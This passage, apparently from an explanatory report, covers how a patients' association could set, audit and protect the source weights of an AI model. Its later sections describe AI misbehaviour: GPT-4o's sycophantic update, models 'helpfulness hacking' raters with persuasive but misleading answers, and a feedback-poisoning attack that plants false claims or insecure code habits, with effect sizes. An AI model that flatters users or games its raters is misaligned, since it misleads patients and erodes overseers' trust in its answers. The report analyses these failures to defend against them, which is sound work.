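In the trial, the share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72, but the trial used only ten queries and did not test for statistical significance. The share of planted false documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and it rose for two queries. On four queries, the weights had more effect when they were further apart. Weights that differed by at most 0.25 raised the share of relevant documents from 0.50 to 0.55, while weights that differed by up to 0.65 raised it to 0.80. If members politely rate every source between 0.7 and 0.9, their list may hardly affect which documents reach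 the model.

Other evidence suggests that filtering by source can help. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) collected 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, with ten web pages for each. They had language models score the authority of the pages' sources and kept only the pages with the highest scores, which they report made the answers much more accurate. The models generally judged authority better from a site's name alone than when they also saw text from the page. One small model's scores correlated with the researchers' measure of authority at 0.67 without the text and 0.29 with it.

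That's a point in favour of a list, which weights text by its source, regardless of how fluent it is. But Yao and colleagues measured authority by PageRank, which scores a site higher when well-linked sites link to it. A patient forum would probably score low, even if its members trust it on side effects. Neither experiment used weights that a community had chosen.

The association could instead put its weights in the prompt, such as an instruction not to rely on the newspaper for medical claims. In a prompt, it can also specify how to use a source, such as reporting the forum's accounts without endorsing them, which it can't do with a filter. But in earlier experiments, models often kept favouring familiar outlets when instructed not to. It's safer to exclude the newspaper with the list and use the prompt for instructions on how to present sources.

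### Four ways to drop the newspaper

The comparison below draws on these experiments and on how each design works. It covers only the vote against the newspaper.

| | Fine-tuning | Removable modules | List for the search | Weights in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of revision | Slow: new examples, training and testing | Immediate, if the newspaper has its own module | Immediate | Immediate |
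| Visibility to members | Low: they can only test the answers | Medium: they can see which modules are active | High: they can read every weight | High, but the effect is uncertain |
| Cost | Moderate, and repeated with each change | High to build, and more computation per answer | Low, plus the work of upkeep | Very low |
| Knowledge absorbed in training | Can change how the model uses it | Removes what the module learned, but not copies elsewhere | Not covered | Covered weakly |
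| Resistance to being overridden | Fairly high, though untested for this use | High, if the association runs the model | High for fetched documents, if the association runs the search | Low |

Fine-tuning could probably reverse the assistant's preference for the newspaper, as it reversed a preference for Amazon in the experiment with online shops. The association could also go back to a version of the model from before it learned this preference, but would lose all later training.

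Fine-tuning has a clear advantage when the assistant answers from memory. Suppose the list blocks the newspaper and the search finds nothing else on how patients cope with the tablet. The model may still answer that the side effects are mild, because the newspaper's article, or a copy, was in its initial training data. Further training could teach it to answer that it has no good source. The list can't do this because it only filters search results, and the model may not follow a prompt that tells it to.

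How much training modules save depends on how often the association changes them. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the modular approach to post-training, with separate modules for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. Replacing one meant retraining only that module and the router. An association that adds ten sources one at a time would train on ten sets of data with modules, but on 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 sets if it retrained on everything after each addition. The modular model averaged 49.1 on the paper's tests, compared with 50.5 for a model retrained from an earlier stage on all the data.

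### When members disagree with the vote

Speed and cost are reasons to let people change the weights when they ask a question, but that leaves open who gets to change them. Under ABC, each user sets their own, which extends the earlier idea of separate weights for each group to individuals, without requiring a vote. OpenMined argues that this would replace decisions by a few people at AI companies with the continuing consent of users and contributors. That is a reasonable political argument, but it isn't an experimental finding. It also assumes that people will use the controls, and many members would probably never open the settings.

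Letting members choose their own weights can also undo a collective decision. The association voted to switch the newspaper off because it had evidence that the manufacturer paid for the coverage. A member who found the newspaper's article reassuring could switch the newspaper back on and read again that many patients manage on one tablet a day. The vote would have no effect on the people most inclined to believe the article.

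ABC gives people who neither ask the question nor own the data no say in which sources are used. If a father asks how much of a medicine to give his daughter, he can choose the sources but she can't, even though she is the one who will take it. When a community sets the weights, it can include people like her or someone who speaks for them.

Source weights set in training protect members who never change the settings, and they're harder for one person to undo on impulse. But they also apply to members who disagree with them. If the association had wrongly accused the newspaper, members who knew that would be stuck with the mistake until the next round of training, and they might struggle to show that it was still affecting the model's answers.

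With a list, the association can fix some entries for everyone and let individual members change others, a compromise that would be awkward to train into a model. For example, it could block the newspaper on dosage for everyone but let individual members restore it for stories about daily life.

### Training a model to follow the list

The association can use both training and a list. Pan and colleagues trained their models to follow credibility labels that arrived with each question. The association could train its assistant once to follow such labels and take the labels from its list. After the vote, it would change the newspaper's label from "high" to "low" on medical topics without retraining the model.

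The general skill of weighing sources may belong in the main model rather than in a removable module. Morrison and colleagues found that FlexOlmo's method of keeping the shared layers fixed worked badly for post-training. They suspect that post-training has to change broad behaviour, including patterns of attention, whereas initial training mostly adds knowledge. Noticing that two documents conflict, or following a label, seems much more like behaviour than knowledge.

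To solve this, they let the shared layers change during parts of each module's training and then averaged them across modules. This weakens the guarantee of removal, because the average still contains something from a module after its owner withdraws. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) has the same problem and recommends keeping the full average only when perfect removal isn't necessary. Incomplete removal matters less for the association, since the shared layers would hold a skill that members want to keep whichever newspapers they trust.

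The combined design still requires a model the association can fine-tune, which rules out many rented models. And if the model was trained on the newspaper's article years ago, there's no document to label.

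## How can a community check that the model weights sources as it chose?

Whether the association uses training, an editable list or both, it has to check whether the assistant's answers follow its weights. Suppose members want the assistant to side with the regulator over the forum in 90 percent of conflicts about dosage, but only 40 percent of conflicts about side effects. The easiest check would be to ask the assistant which source it gives more weight on each topic.

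### Why asking the model isn't enough

Schuster and colleagues asked each of their 13 models which of two sources it would rate as more credible, using 20 wordings and showing every pair in both orders. They then compared these answers with the choices the same model had made between conflicting descriptions. They did this for 15 contrasts between sources, such as newspaper against private person, which gave 195 comparisons. In 139 of them, the stated preference had the same direction as the behaviour but was significantly stronger. In 38, the stated preference was the opposite of the model's behaviour.

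The 38 reversals are the more obvious problem, but the 139 exaggerations matter too. A model whose stated preference is to favour the regulator almost always might follow it much less often, and an association with a target of 40 percent needs to know the actual rate. The models' stated preferences were also more alike than their actual choices, perhaps because the stated preferences repeat a conventional view of who is credible.

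Khan and colleagues found that the mismatch between stated and observed rankings varied widely with the model and the type of source. When asked directly, for instance, GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour news outlets with fewer followers on X, but its choices favoured outlets with more. They conclude that auditors should test a model under conditions close to its real use.

### Swapping the names

A *source-swap test* measures behaviour by keeping the content fixed and exchanging the names attached to it. The association could write a question about an invented tablet, with one document that sets the dose at two tablets a day and another that sets it at one. Each question then needs four versions:

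| Version | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regulator: two tablets | Forum: one tablet |
| 2 | Forum: one tablet | Regulator: two tablets |
| 3 | Regulator: one tablet | Forum: two tablets |
| 4 | Forum: two tablets | Regulator: one tablet |

A model that always answers "two tablets", whatever the names, matches the regulator in versions 1 and 2 and the forum in versions 3 and 4, so it scores 50 percent. A model that always gives the first document's answer also scores 50 percent. A score that consistently differs from 50 percent therefore shows that the names affect the answer.

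The association should also run each conflict without naming the sources, as Schuster and colleagues did. If the model answers "two tablets" in every version because it gives "one tablet" a low probability, the association learns little from that question about how the model weights sources, and a test full of such questions would move any measured preference towards 50 percent. Questions are most informative when the model gives both answers nearly equal probability without the names.

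The test should use the sources' real names, in the forms the assistant will see, since models may treat an outlet's name and its social media handle differently. Part of the test should use full written answers, because a good answer about side effects will often include information from both the leaflet and the forum. Members who read these answers could count "reports both" separately instead of assigning each answer to one source.

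Swapping names shows how the model treats two documents already in its input. If the search component never fetches the forum, the model can pass every swap test and members will still get answers based on the leaflet. The association would have to check separately which documents reach the model on real questions.

### Passing on dosage and failing on side effects

Suppose the association runs 100 questions on each topic and gets these results:

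| Topic | Regulator preferred, target | Regulator preferred, measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosage | 90% | 92% | 2 points |
| Side effects | 40% | 85% | 45 points |

The model seems to generally prefer the regulator, which matches the community's decision only on dosage. If the community had tested only dosage, it would have approved a model that ignored half of that decision.

Chance could easily explain the error on dosage but not the one on side effects. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 85 to 96 percent on dosage and from about 77 to 91 percent on side effects. These intervals count each question once because its four versions share their content, and treating all 400 results as independent would make the audit look more precise than it is.

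Averaging over topics can hide the problem. The two targets average 65 percent, so a model that sided with the regulator 65 percent of the time on every topic would match that average exactly while missing each target by 25 points.

The association should also run the test before it trains the model. If the model already scored 91 percent on dosage and 86 percent on side effects, the association's training changed almost nothing, and the good result on dosage came from the developer's earlier training.

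### Removing a document

Swap tests use invented conflicts, so a member can't use them to find out why the assistant gave her a particular answer. An auditor can investigate that with *ablation*, which means removing part of the input and measuring how the answer changes.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turned this into a general method. They take an answer that the model has already written, delete random sets of sentences from the documents, and record the probability *p* that the model would still write the same answer. Then they fit a simple formula to the results:

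$$\ln\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence *i* is in the input and 0 if it isn't, and the weight $w_i$ is that sentence's score. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This reduces the number of model runs needed. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough, whereas deleting each sentence in turn would have taken 98.

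The association can treat each of its three documents as a single unit, which leaves only eight combinations to try. Suppose the assistant writes that exhaustion keeps many forum members off work. If removing the forum post lowers the probability of that sentence from 0.8 to 0.2, the log-odds fall from 1.39 to −1.39, and the forum's weight is about 2.8. If removing the newspaper lowers it only to 0.75, the newspaper's weight is about 0.3. (If the company that rents out the model doesn't reveal these probabilities, the association can ask the question repeatedly and count how often the claim appears.)

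Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. If the assistant misreads the leaflet and calls fatigue common, no document supports the claim, so checking citations won't reveal where it came from. Ablation can still identify the leaflet as the cause. The researchers also tested their ablation method, ContextCite, on cases where the cause was known. When they planted an instruction in a document and the model obeyed it, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95 percent of the time.

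Ablation is much less reliable when information is repeated. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied long reports and papers in which the same fact appears more than once, for example in a chart and again in the summary. For questions that a model had answered correctly, they first masked the place that the benchmark listed as the evidence, then masked every copy of the fact. Across four models, 41 to 56 percent of the correct answers stayed correct after the first masking but not after the second. An auditor who stopped after the first would have wrongly concluded that those answers didn't depend on the fact.

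Dozens of forum posts about exhaustion would cause the same problem, since removing any one of them leaves the rest. The association should therefore find all the posts that make the same claim and remove them at once. In three of the models, an automatic search for copies closed 78 percent of the gap between masking one copy and masking all of them. Even if the search found every copy, the audit couldn't attribute the claim to either the newspaper or the forum if both mention exhaustion and the claim disappears only when both are removed.

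The model's memory causes a similar problem. If the model learned the regulator's dose in training, removing the leaflet doesn't change the answer, so the leaflet gets a low score even though it supports that answer. In Yuan and colleagues' test, *GPT-6.1 Sol* kept 53.1 percent of its correct answers when every known copy was masked. This may partly reflect memory, though the model could also have inferred some answers from what remained.

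This is a particular danger when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) fine-tuned three open models on cybersecurity texts. They gave the models questions with six passages each, three of them from those texts, and used ContextCite and three other methods to rank the passages by influence. The rankings before and after fine-tuning agreed poorly, scoring between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.33. When they adapted the methods to tell whether a passage's contribution came from the input or from the model's memory, none did noticeably better than random guessing.

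If the association's training examples contain the leaflet's text, the leaflet's score could fall because the model has memorised that text, and members might think the model had stopped giving weight to the regulator. The association can avoid this by testing with invented documents that appear nowhere in the training data. When it uses real questions, it can also ask the model each one without any documents. If the model gives the same answer, a low score for the leaflet is little evidence of how the model weights the regulator.

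### Does attention identify the source?

An auditor with access to the model's parameters could try reading its attention instead of removing documents. The earlier arguments against this were mostly general, but researchers have since tested it on cases where they knew which document the model used.

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) gave five open models two documents with different answers to the same question, both of which contradicted what the model had learned in training. The model's answer therefore showed which document it had used. For example, if it placed a football club in Ankara, it had used the document that mentioned Ankara. The paper then tested whether four highlight explanation methods ranked words from that document above words from the other.

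Attention from one influential head in the last layer barely distinguished the two documents. Ablating one token at a time worked better but gave unstable results. The best method, MechLight, searches all the layers for the head that most raises the chosen answer above its rival, and looks at where that head attends. Knowing MechLight's five highest scores removed 24.9 percent of the uncertainty about which document the model had used, compared with 17.9 percent for ablation. Attention can therefore be informative if an auditor picks the right head, but even MechLight left three quarters of the uncertainty.

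All four methods got worse as the documents got longer, and all were biased by position. With long documents, the two attention-based methods tended to favour the earlier one, while ablation and the gradient-based method tended to favour the later one. An auditor who always put the leaflet first could mistake this bias for evidence of how the model weights the regulator. The models had at most seven billion parameters, and one was GPT-2 XL from 2019, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems.

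Results also depend on the model and on how an auditor adds up attention. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues averaged attention over every head, it performed nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama 3 8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. *AttnTrace* (2025) describes a simple baseline that averages attention over all of a document's tokens. By that measure, a decisive 20-token forum sentence would score 50 times lower inside a 1,000-token thread that the model otherwise ignored than it would on its own. At most, the association can use attention to choose which documents to remove first.

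### Looking for the answer in the training data

If the association blocks the newspaper and the assistant still tells members that many patients manage on one tablet a day, the claim may come from the model's training.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches for such claims in the full training data of Ai2's OLMo models, about 4.6 trillion tokens. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data and keeps the most distinctive ones. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by relevance to the conversation. A presorted index of the data lets it do this in about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

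Finding the newspaper's sentence this way would show members that the model had seen it, but not that the newspaper caused the answer. The same words might appear on other websites, and the model might have written them anyway. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes of an answer or as evidence for it.

Finding no match is also weak evidence that the model didn't learn a claim from a source, because the tool matches only exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Every new name broke a match, and the tool performed badly on passages longer than 15 tokens. The tool would probably also miss a model's paraphrase of the newspaper.

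Finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact is a separate task, which *TRAK* (2023) calls fact tracing. Liu and colleagues consider one classical approach, based on gradients, to need too much computation for trillions of tokens. It might be more practical for the few thousand examples that the association used for its own fine-tuning.

The association can't run OLMoTrace on a rented model unless the developer opens the training data. It can still ask the model about the tablet without giving it any documents and see whether the claim appears. If it does, the model can produce the claim from its training alone, but the test doesn't show where in the training data the claim came from.

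### Who decides what counts as a correct answer?

The association could have another language model judge the written answers in the audit, but the results of *VASTU*, the test of how well models recognise what online communities value, suggest caution. The test used 75,000 Reddit comments, and for each community the models had to tell comments with scores in the top 5 percent from those in the bottom 70 percent.

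The results use AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen valued comment above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best prompted model, GPT-4o, reached 0.62 when it also saw the community's description and the comment being answered. ModernBERT, a much smaller text classifier, reached 0.74 when trained separately on each community and 0.73 when trained on all of them together. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help consistently, and GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, scored only 0.53 with a plain prompt.

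Training on what communities had approved therefore mattered much more than having a separate classifier for each one. Newer models might do better, and upvotes from 2016 and 2017 are a rough measure of what a community values. But even the best classifier was often wrong, so a model's output shouldn't replace members' judgments in an audit.

Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024) show in *Wikibench* how members could build the test set themselves. They recruited 12 Wikipedia editors for a week to collect edits and label each one as damaging or harmless, and as made in good or bad faith. Each editor recorded a personal label and whether they had low confidence in it. The group also kept a shared label for each edit, which anyone could change and discuss. The resulting dataset had 757 edits.

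Two models that detect damaging edits changed places when they were scored on the editors' labels. The developers of the newer model, Revert-Risk, had reported that it beat the older one, ORES, in almost every scenario when tested on whether other editors later undid an edit. On the editors' labels, ORES scored 0.84 and Revert-Risk 0.79, on the same scale as *VASTU*. In one case, Revert-Risk flagged an edit that had removed vandalism, and the vandal had indeed undone it. People's past actions were a poor substitute for asking them which decision was right. The association would make a similar mistake if it graded its assistant by which links members had clicked.

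There is some evidence that the shared labels represented more than those 12 people. Kuo and colleagues took 33 edits on which the new labels differed from older ones that volunteers had assigned while working alone, and asked five other editors to discuss them afresh. This second group tended to agree with the new labels. The check was small, and all the participants had volunteered.

The association could adopt the procedure with few changes. Members would save real questions as they used the assistant, label which source should lead the answer, and mark how sure they were. Keeping each member's labels would help the association interpret disagreement. If members split evenly and most are unsure, the question is probably ambiguous and needs rewriting. If they are confident but still split evenly, they want different things, and the association shouldn't count either answer as a mistake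 in the audit.

### When to repeat the audit

One Wikipedia editor whom Kuo and colleagues interviewed while designing the system wanted to keep adding new data so that the community could "continue to re-evaluate" its models. There is no established interval for retesting source weights, and a fixed schedule would miss the most important changes. The association should instead retest whenever it retrains the model, edits its list, changes the prompt, or learns that the company behind the assistant has updated it. Further training can change source preferences, so even an update meant to improve something else could undo the association's work.

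A quick test can catch a large failure. If the model really favoured the regulator on only 40 percent of side-effect questions, it would do so on 17 or more out of 20 in fewer than one test in 10,000. Detecting a small change takes a bigger sample. With 100 new questions each time, a fall from 92 to 86 percent on dosage could easily be due to chance. Repeating some of the old questions makes such a change easier to detect, while adding new ones guards against the model having learned the old ones.

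Changes in the sources are harder to notice. Suppose the forum's moderators leave and paid posts fill the side effects section. In a swap test, the assistant would still side with the forum 60 percent of the time, as members had asked, because the test uses invented content and measures only the effect of the forum's name. Somebody has to read a sample of the forum's new posts and judge whether it still deserves that weight.

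Over two years, many of the members who chose the 40 percent target might leave, and new members might prefer 60 percent. A model that still scored 40 would pass the audit but no longer match what the members want, so the association should vote on the targets again from time to time.

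## What happens when the community is mistaken or its feedback is manipulated?

An assistant can pass every audit and still mislead people, because an audit only compares its answers with the weights members chose. Members may have trusted the wrong source in good faith, or somebody may have tampered with the ratings. Honest mistakes are probably more common, and researchers have studied them for longer.

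### Ordinary people and fact-checkers

In two surveys, psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked roughly 2,000 Americans how familiar they were with 60 news outlets and how much they trusted each one. The list included mainstream outlets, "hyperpartisan" political sites such as Breitbart and Daily Kos, and sites that publish made-up stories. MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?* gives average ratings from one of the surveys, on a scale from 1 to 5.

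| Type of outlet | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream outlets | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Fox News | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Hyperpartisan sites | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Fake news sites | 1.9 | 1.7 |

Democrats and Republicans both trusted mainstream outlets more than hyperpartisan sites, by 1.1 and 0.5 points respectively. When Pennycook and Rand gave the two parties equal weight, the combined ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of eight professional fact-checkers.

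That figure should only partly reassure the patients' association. Nieman Lab's *Individually, people aren’t great at judging news sources* (2019) explains that the agreement came largely from the very low ratings both groups gave to hyperpartisan and fake sites. The two groups disagreed much more when they rated only mainstream outlets. So a crowd can pick out the worst sources about as well as professionals can, but the association has to choose between a regulator, a newspaper and a forum, none of which exists to publish made-up stories.

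When Pennycook and Rand left out ratings from people who didn't know an outlet, the crowd became much less able to tell good outlets from bad. Only about 15 percent of people knew the hyperpartisan sites and 9 percent the fake ones, according to CJR's *New study finds trust in traditional media (mostly) transcends partisanship* (2019), and those people trusted them far more than everyone else did. On a scale from 0 to 1, Republicans who knew the outlets rated hyperpartisan sites 0.45 and mainstream outlets 0.40, while Democrats who knew them gave ratings of 0.38 and 0.57. Rand's explanation, in MIT News, is that most people who know fake news sites like them. In 2018, Facebook had planned to count ratings only from readers who knew an outlet, which would have excluded the most useful sceptics.

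The association's rating form could repeat Facebook's mistake, because its "don't know" box would leave the forum's regulars to rate the forum. Without the box, though, members would probably mark down a good medical journal they had never heard of, because people are sceptical of anything unfamiliar. Pennycook and Rand suggest showing people a sample of an outlet's content before they rate it. The association could show every member the same ten forum posts.

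Later research has asked people to judge claims instead of outlets. In *Can the crowd judge truthfulness?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers assess statements about COVID-19 and give evidence for their verdicts, and found that the crowd could judge them accurately. Assessing these statements is closer to answering a question about a medicine than rating trust in Breitbart is, but the result doesn't show that patients would be equally accurate about side effects.

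The association could find out cheaply by borrowing the design of *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, in which each participant rated 20 articles from a set of 207 and professional fact-checkers rated all 207. A pharmacist might check 200 claims from the association's sources while 300 members each judged 20 of them. That would produce 30 judgments per claim, enough to see on which topics members' trust matches accuracy.

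### When members trust an unreliable source

Suppose members rated the forum 0.8 on which other medicines are safe to take with the tablet, but the pharmacist finds that it is right about this only 60 percent of the time.

The association could follow the members anyway, since it's their assistant and adults may take risks with their own health. But a newly diagnosed patient who never rated anything would get the same answers and have no reason to doubt them.

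Another option is an *accuracy floor*, a minimum record that a source needs before members' trust in it counts:

$$w(s,t)=\begin{cases}T(s,t) & \text{if } A(s,t)\ge a_t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $T(s,t)$ is members' trust in source *s* on topic *t*, $A(s,t)$ is the share of the source's checked claims that were right, and $a_t$ is the minimum share required for that topic. If the minimum for drug combinations is 0.9, the forum's weight on that topic falls from 0.8 to zero. Describing what exhaustion is like has no minimum, so the forum keeps the weight members gave it there.

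A sharp cut-off needs a lot of checking to be fair. If a source gets 18 of 20 claims right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 97 percent, so whether it passed would depend on luck. A source near the cut-off should get more checks before it loses its place.

For social media, Pennycook and Rand more gently propose penalising the least trusted sites heavily and treating sites above a threshold much more alike, which uses the crowd for the job it does well. This wouldn't help with the forum, because the threshold depends on trust and the forum's members trust it too much.

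The association could instead have the assistant show the disagreement. The assistant would give the regulator's warning, mention that many forum members say the combination is safe, and add how often the forum has been wrong about similar questions. The evidence that people act on such information is mixed. Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, put credibility labels on sources in people's real social feeds and search results. After three weeks, they detected no average change in how much news people read from low-quality sources, and they ruled out even small effects on belief in popular misinformation. By contrast, *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment* reports a benefit from credibility information in a simulated social network. The field experiment is better evidence about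 everyday behaviour, because people in a simulation have little else to look at.

The source of a correction may matter less than expected. In *Trust the crowd* (Vu and Saling, 2026), 102 participants saw false posts with corrections from either experts or Community Notes, and both kinds reduced confidence in the posts. Members might therefore listen to a warning from other patients as readily as to one from a pharmacist. The experiment doesn't show how often the crowd's corrections are right, and a mistaken correction might be just as convincing.

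An accuracy floor makes the most sense for claims that somebody can check and that could injure a patient if wrong, such as claims about drug combinations. For questions such as whether to tell an employer about exhaustion, showing members where the sources differ is enough.

### Who sets the floor?

Many people don't accept professional fact-checkers as neutral. Political Wire's *Most Republicans Say Fact Checkers Are Biased* (2019) reports a Pew survey in which 70 percent of Republicans and 29 percent of Democrats said fact-checkers tend to favour one side. Independents split almost evenly.

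Replacing professional fact-checkers with a crowd doesn't necessarily change the verdicts. Indicator describes a 2025 working paper by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, which found that Community Notes also flags Republicans more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation. This may be because right-leaning falsehoods are more common on X. Uneven verdicts don't prove that a checker is biased, but they can still drive away its audience.

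The regulator may be an unreliable judge of a medicine. Schuster and colleagues hold that trust in institutions is generally good, but besides the risk to marginalised voices, they warn that outside interests can lobby and capture institutions. If the tablet's manufacturer had persuaded the regulator to keep describing fatigue as rare, and the association measured accuracy by agreement with the leaflet, the forum would fail the accuracy test even though it was right about fatigue.

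The checker should compare claims with evidence that neither side controls, such as later studies and hospital records. The floor should apply only to checkable claims, so the assistant can still report patients' own accounts of exhaustion.

The members could authorise all this, provided they vote before anyone knows which sources will fail. They would decide which topics have a floor, how high it is, who does the checking and how to appeal. It's much easier to agree to a fair test in general than to accept that a favourite source has failed it. The pharmacist would then publish every checked claim with the evidence, so that a member who spots an error can get the result changed. The developer may still impose a stricter floor, which the association should probably welcome on dosage.

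### Ratings that reward agreement

Even members who trust the right sources may give high ratings to the wrong answers. The best-documented failure of this kind came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT. The new version's answers were noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning that they were geared towards pleasing users. They flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

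OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company thinks this happened. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so nobody can say how much the ratings contributed.

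A useful signal can do harm when it has too much weight. For example, a member might tell the assistant that she plans to halve her dose. One possible answer politely disagrees and cites the leaflet, while another supports her and cites the forum.

| Answer | Accuracy score | Predicted user rating | Reward if ratings count for 20% | Reward if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the leaflet, disagrees | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
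| Cites the forum, agrees | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The agreeable answer scores higher when ratings count for more than 37.5 percent of the total. OpenAI hasn't published the weighting it used, and its account describes how the model treated users but includes no measurements of which sources the model used. But if a member has already named the source she believes, agreeing with her means favouring that source.

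OpenAI's checks before the launch failed for a related reason. The model did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but the trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of evidence that had helped to distort the model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It finished the rollout on April 25 and began reversing it three days later.

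Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The association could do something similar by asking members to rate an answer again after their next medical appointment. It could also test for sycophancy by asking the assistant each question twice, once neutrally and once as a member who says she believes the forum. If the assistant switches to the forum's dose in the second version, it's deferring to the member instead of following the source weights. The association should also keep the previous version of its model, since OpenAI could repair the damage quickly only because it had an earlier version to restore.

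### Answers that persuade their raters

A model can also learn to get high ratings by sounding right. Li and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking" and expect the danger to grow as models improve, because a capable model could assemble convincing evidence for nearly any claim.

Even a small gap between what people like and what is true can make a model trained on their approval less accurate. Suppose the assistant drafts 90 accurate answers and 10 polished but misleading ones. Members approve 45 of the accurate drafts (50 percent) and 8 of the misleading ones (80 percent). Misleading answers therefore make up 10 percent of the drafts but about 15 percent of the approved answers. Training on those approvals would make misleading answers more common in the next round, and members' approvals would then raise their share again.

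Bridging offers little protection here. It filters out answers that appeal to only one camp, but a false claim would score very well if both camps found it convincing and neither could check it.

Li and colleagues propose having two AI systems debate a note to help raters judge it. One would check the sources for misrepresentation and look for contrary evidence, the other would defend the note, and the rater would decide between them. They acknowledge that these systems could make the same mistakes as the note's writer. They also worry that AI writers could produce more notes than people have time to rate carefully.

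As a cheaper safeguard, the association could pick 50 approved answers at random each month and have someone open every cited page. If the share of misleading answers and members' ratings both rose from month to month, the assistant would be learning to persuade members.

### Poisoned feedback

Developers who train on users' ratings often assume that one person's votes will have little effect among everyone else's. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on small open models in *LLM Hypnosis*. Their attacker was an ordinary user who could ask questions and vote but couldn't edit the training data or write the model's answers. Such a user can prompt the model so that it sometimes produces a false claim, then upvote the claim whenever it appears.

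In one experiment, an attacker supplied 200 of 2,000 training examples, and the model then chose a false description of an invented animal in 65 percent of two-option questions, up from 5 percent. In another, on false financial news, only 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to pick the false headline 73 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent without poisoned data.

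The number of bad ratings mattered much more than their share of the total. Hillel and colleagues suspect this is because the bad ratings all push the model in one direction, while ordinary ratings are about other subjects and don't counteract them. A large membership would therefore protect the association less than one might expect.

The attack was far less effective when the model wrote its own answers instead of choosing between two. With up to 2,000 poisoned examples, it reverted to its original factual claims, and when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, false claims appeared in only 16 percent of its answers. The reported effect was also much smaller with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, at 11 percent on two-option questions and 5 percent in free answers. These results should ease fears that a single malicious user could change what ChatGPT presents as fact.

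The results for habits are less reassuring. With only 200 poisoned examples, the model used an insecure setting in 60 percent of open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues think it's easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. If they're right, source weights could be a fairly easy target, because the assistant can already quote both the leaflet and the forum, but they didn't test this.

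The damage would also be hard to notice. The poisoned models scored about the same as before on a general knowledge test, so the association would have to test the particular topics someone might want to influence.

Hillel and colleagues tested no defences, but their results suggest which ones to try first. If the association counted at most ten ratings per member on each topic, 100 bad ratings on a topic would require ten people instead of one. The association could also train only on answers to questions it chose itself, since the attacker in these experiments needed to write the questions. But it would then lose the ratings from real questions, which members most want answered well.

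A cap on each member's influence does little if one person can open ten accounts. A patients' association can prevent this more easily than a public website can, because it can check that new members have a prescription when they join. Some carers and former patients would fail that check, so the association would need another way to admit them. The check also wouldn't stop a supplement seller from recruiting real patients.

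### Coordinated raters

A cap on each person's ratings won't stop genuine members, or convincing fakes, from coordinating their ratings of a source. The usual defense is bridging, which gives a source a high score only if raters from more than one camp support it. How well this works depends on which camp the coordinated raters appear to belong to.

In the earlier example, a hundred members rated the newspaper on side effects. The eighty who feel fine each gave it a 1, and the twenty with severe exhaustion each gave it a 0. Suppose the manufacturer gets ten people into the association, and all of them rate the newspaper 1. The bridging scores below use the same simplified calculation as before.

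| Where the ratings place the ten newcomers | Newspaper's average | Newspaper's bridging score |
|---|---|---|
| No newcomers | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| With the eighty | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| With the twenty | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Newcomers who look like the majority don't raise the score, because the majority's rating is already at its maximum. But newcomers with a record of agreeing with the minority of twenty raise it by 0.17, about nine times as much as they raise the average. Bridging gives a small camp as much weight as a large one, so infiltrating the small camp is unusually effective.

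The association could reduce this risk by grouping members according to something it can verify, such as a doctor's report of severe side effects, instead of inferring the groups from ratings. That seems intrusive for a vote on a newspaper, and the most exhausted members may be the least willing to do the paperwork. A waiting period before new members' ratings count would be easier for members to accept, although a manufacturer willing to wait could still manipulate the ratings.

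### Voting rules that reward honesty

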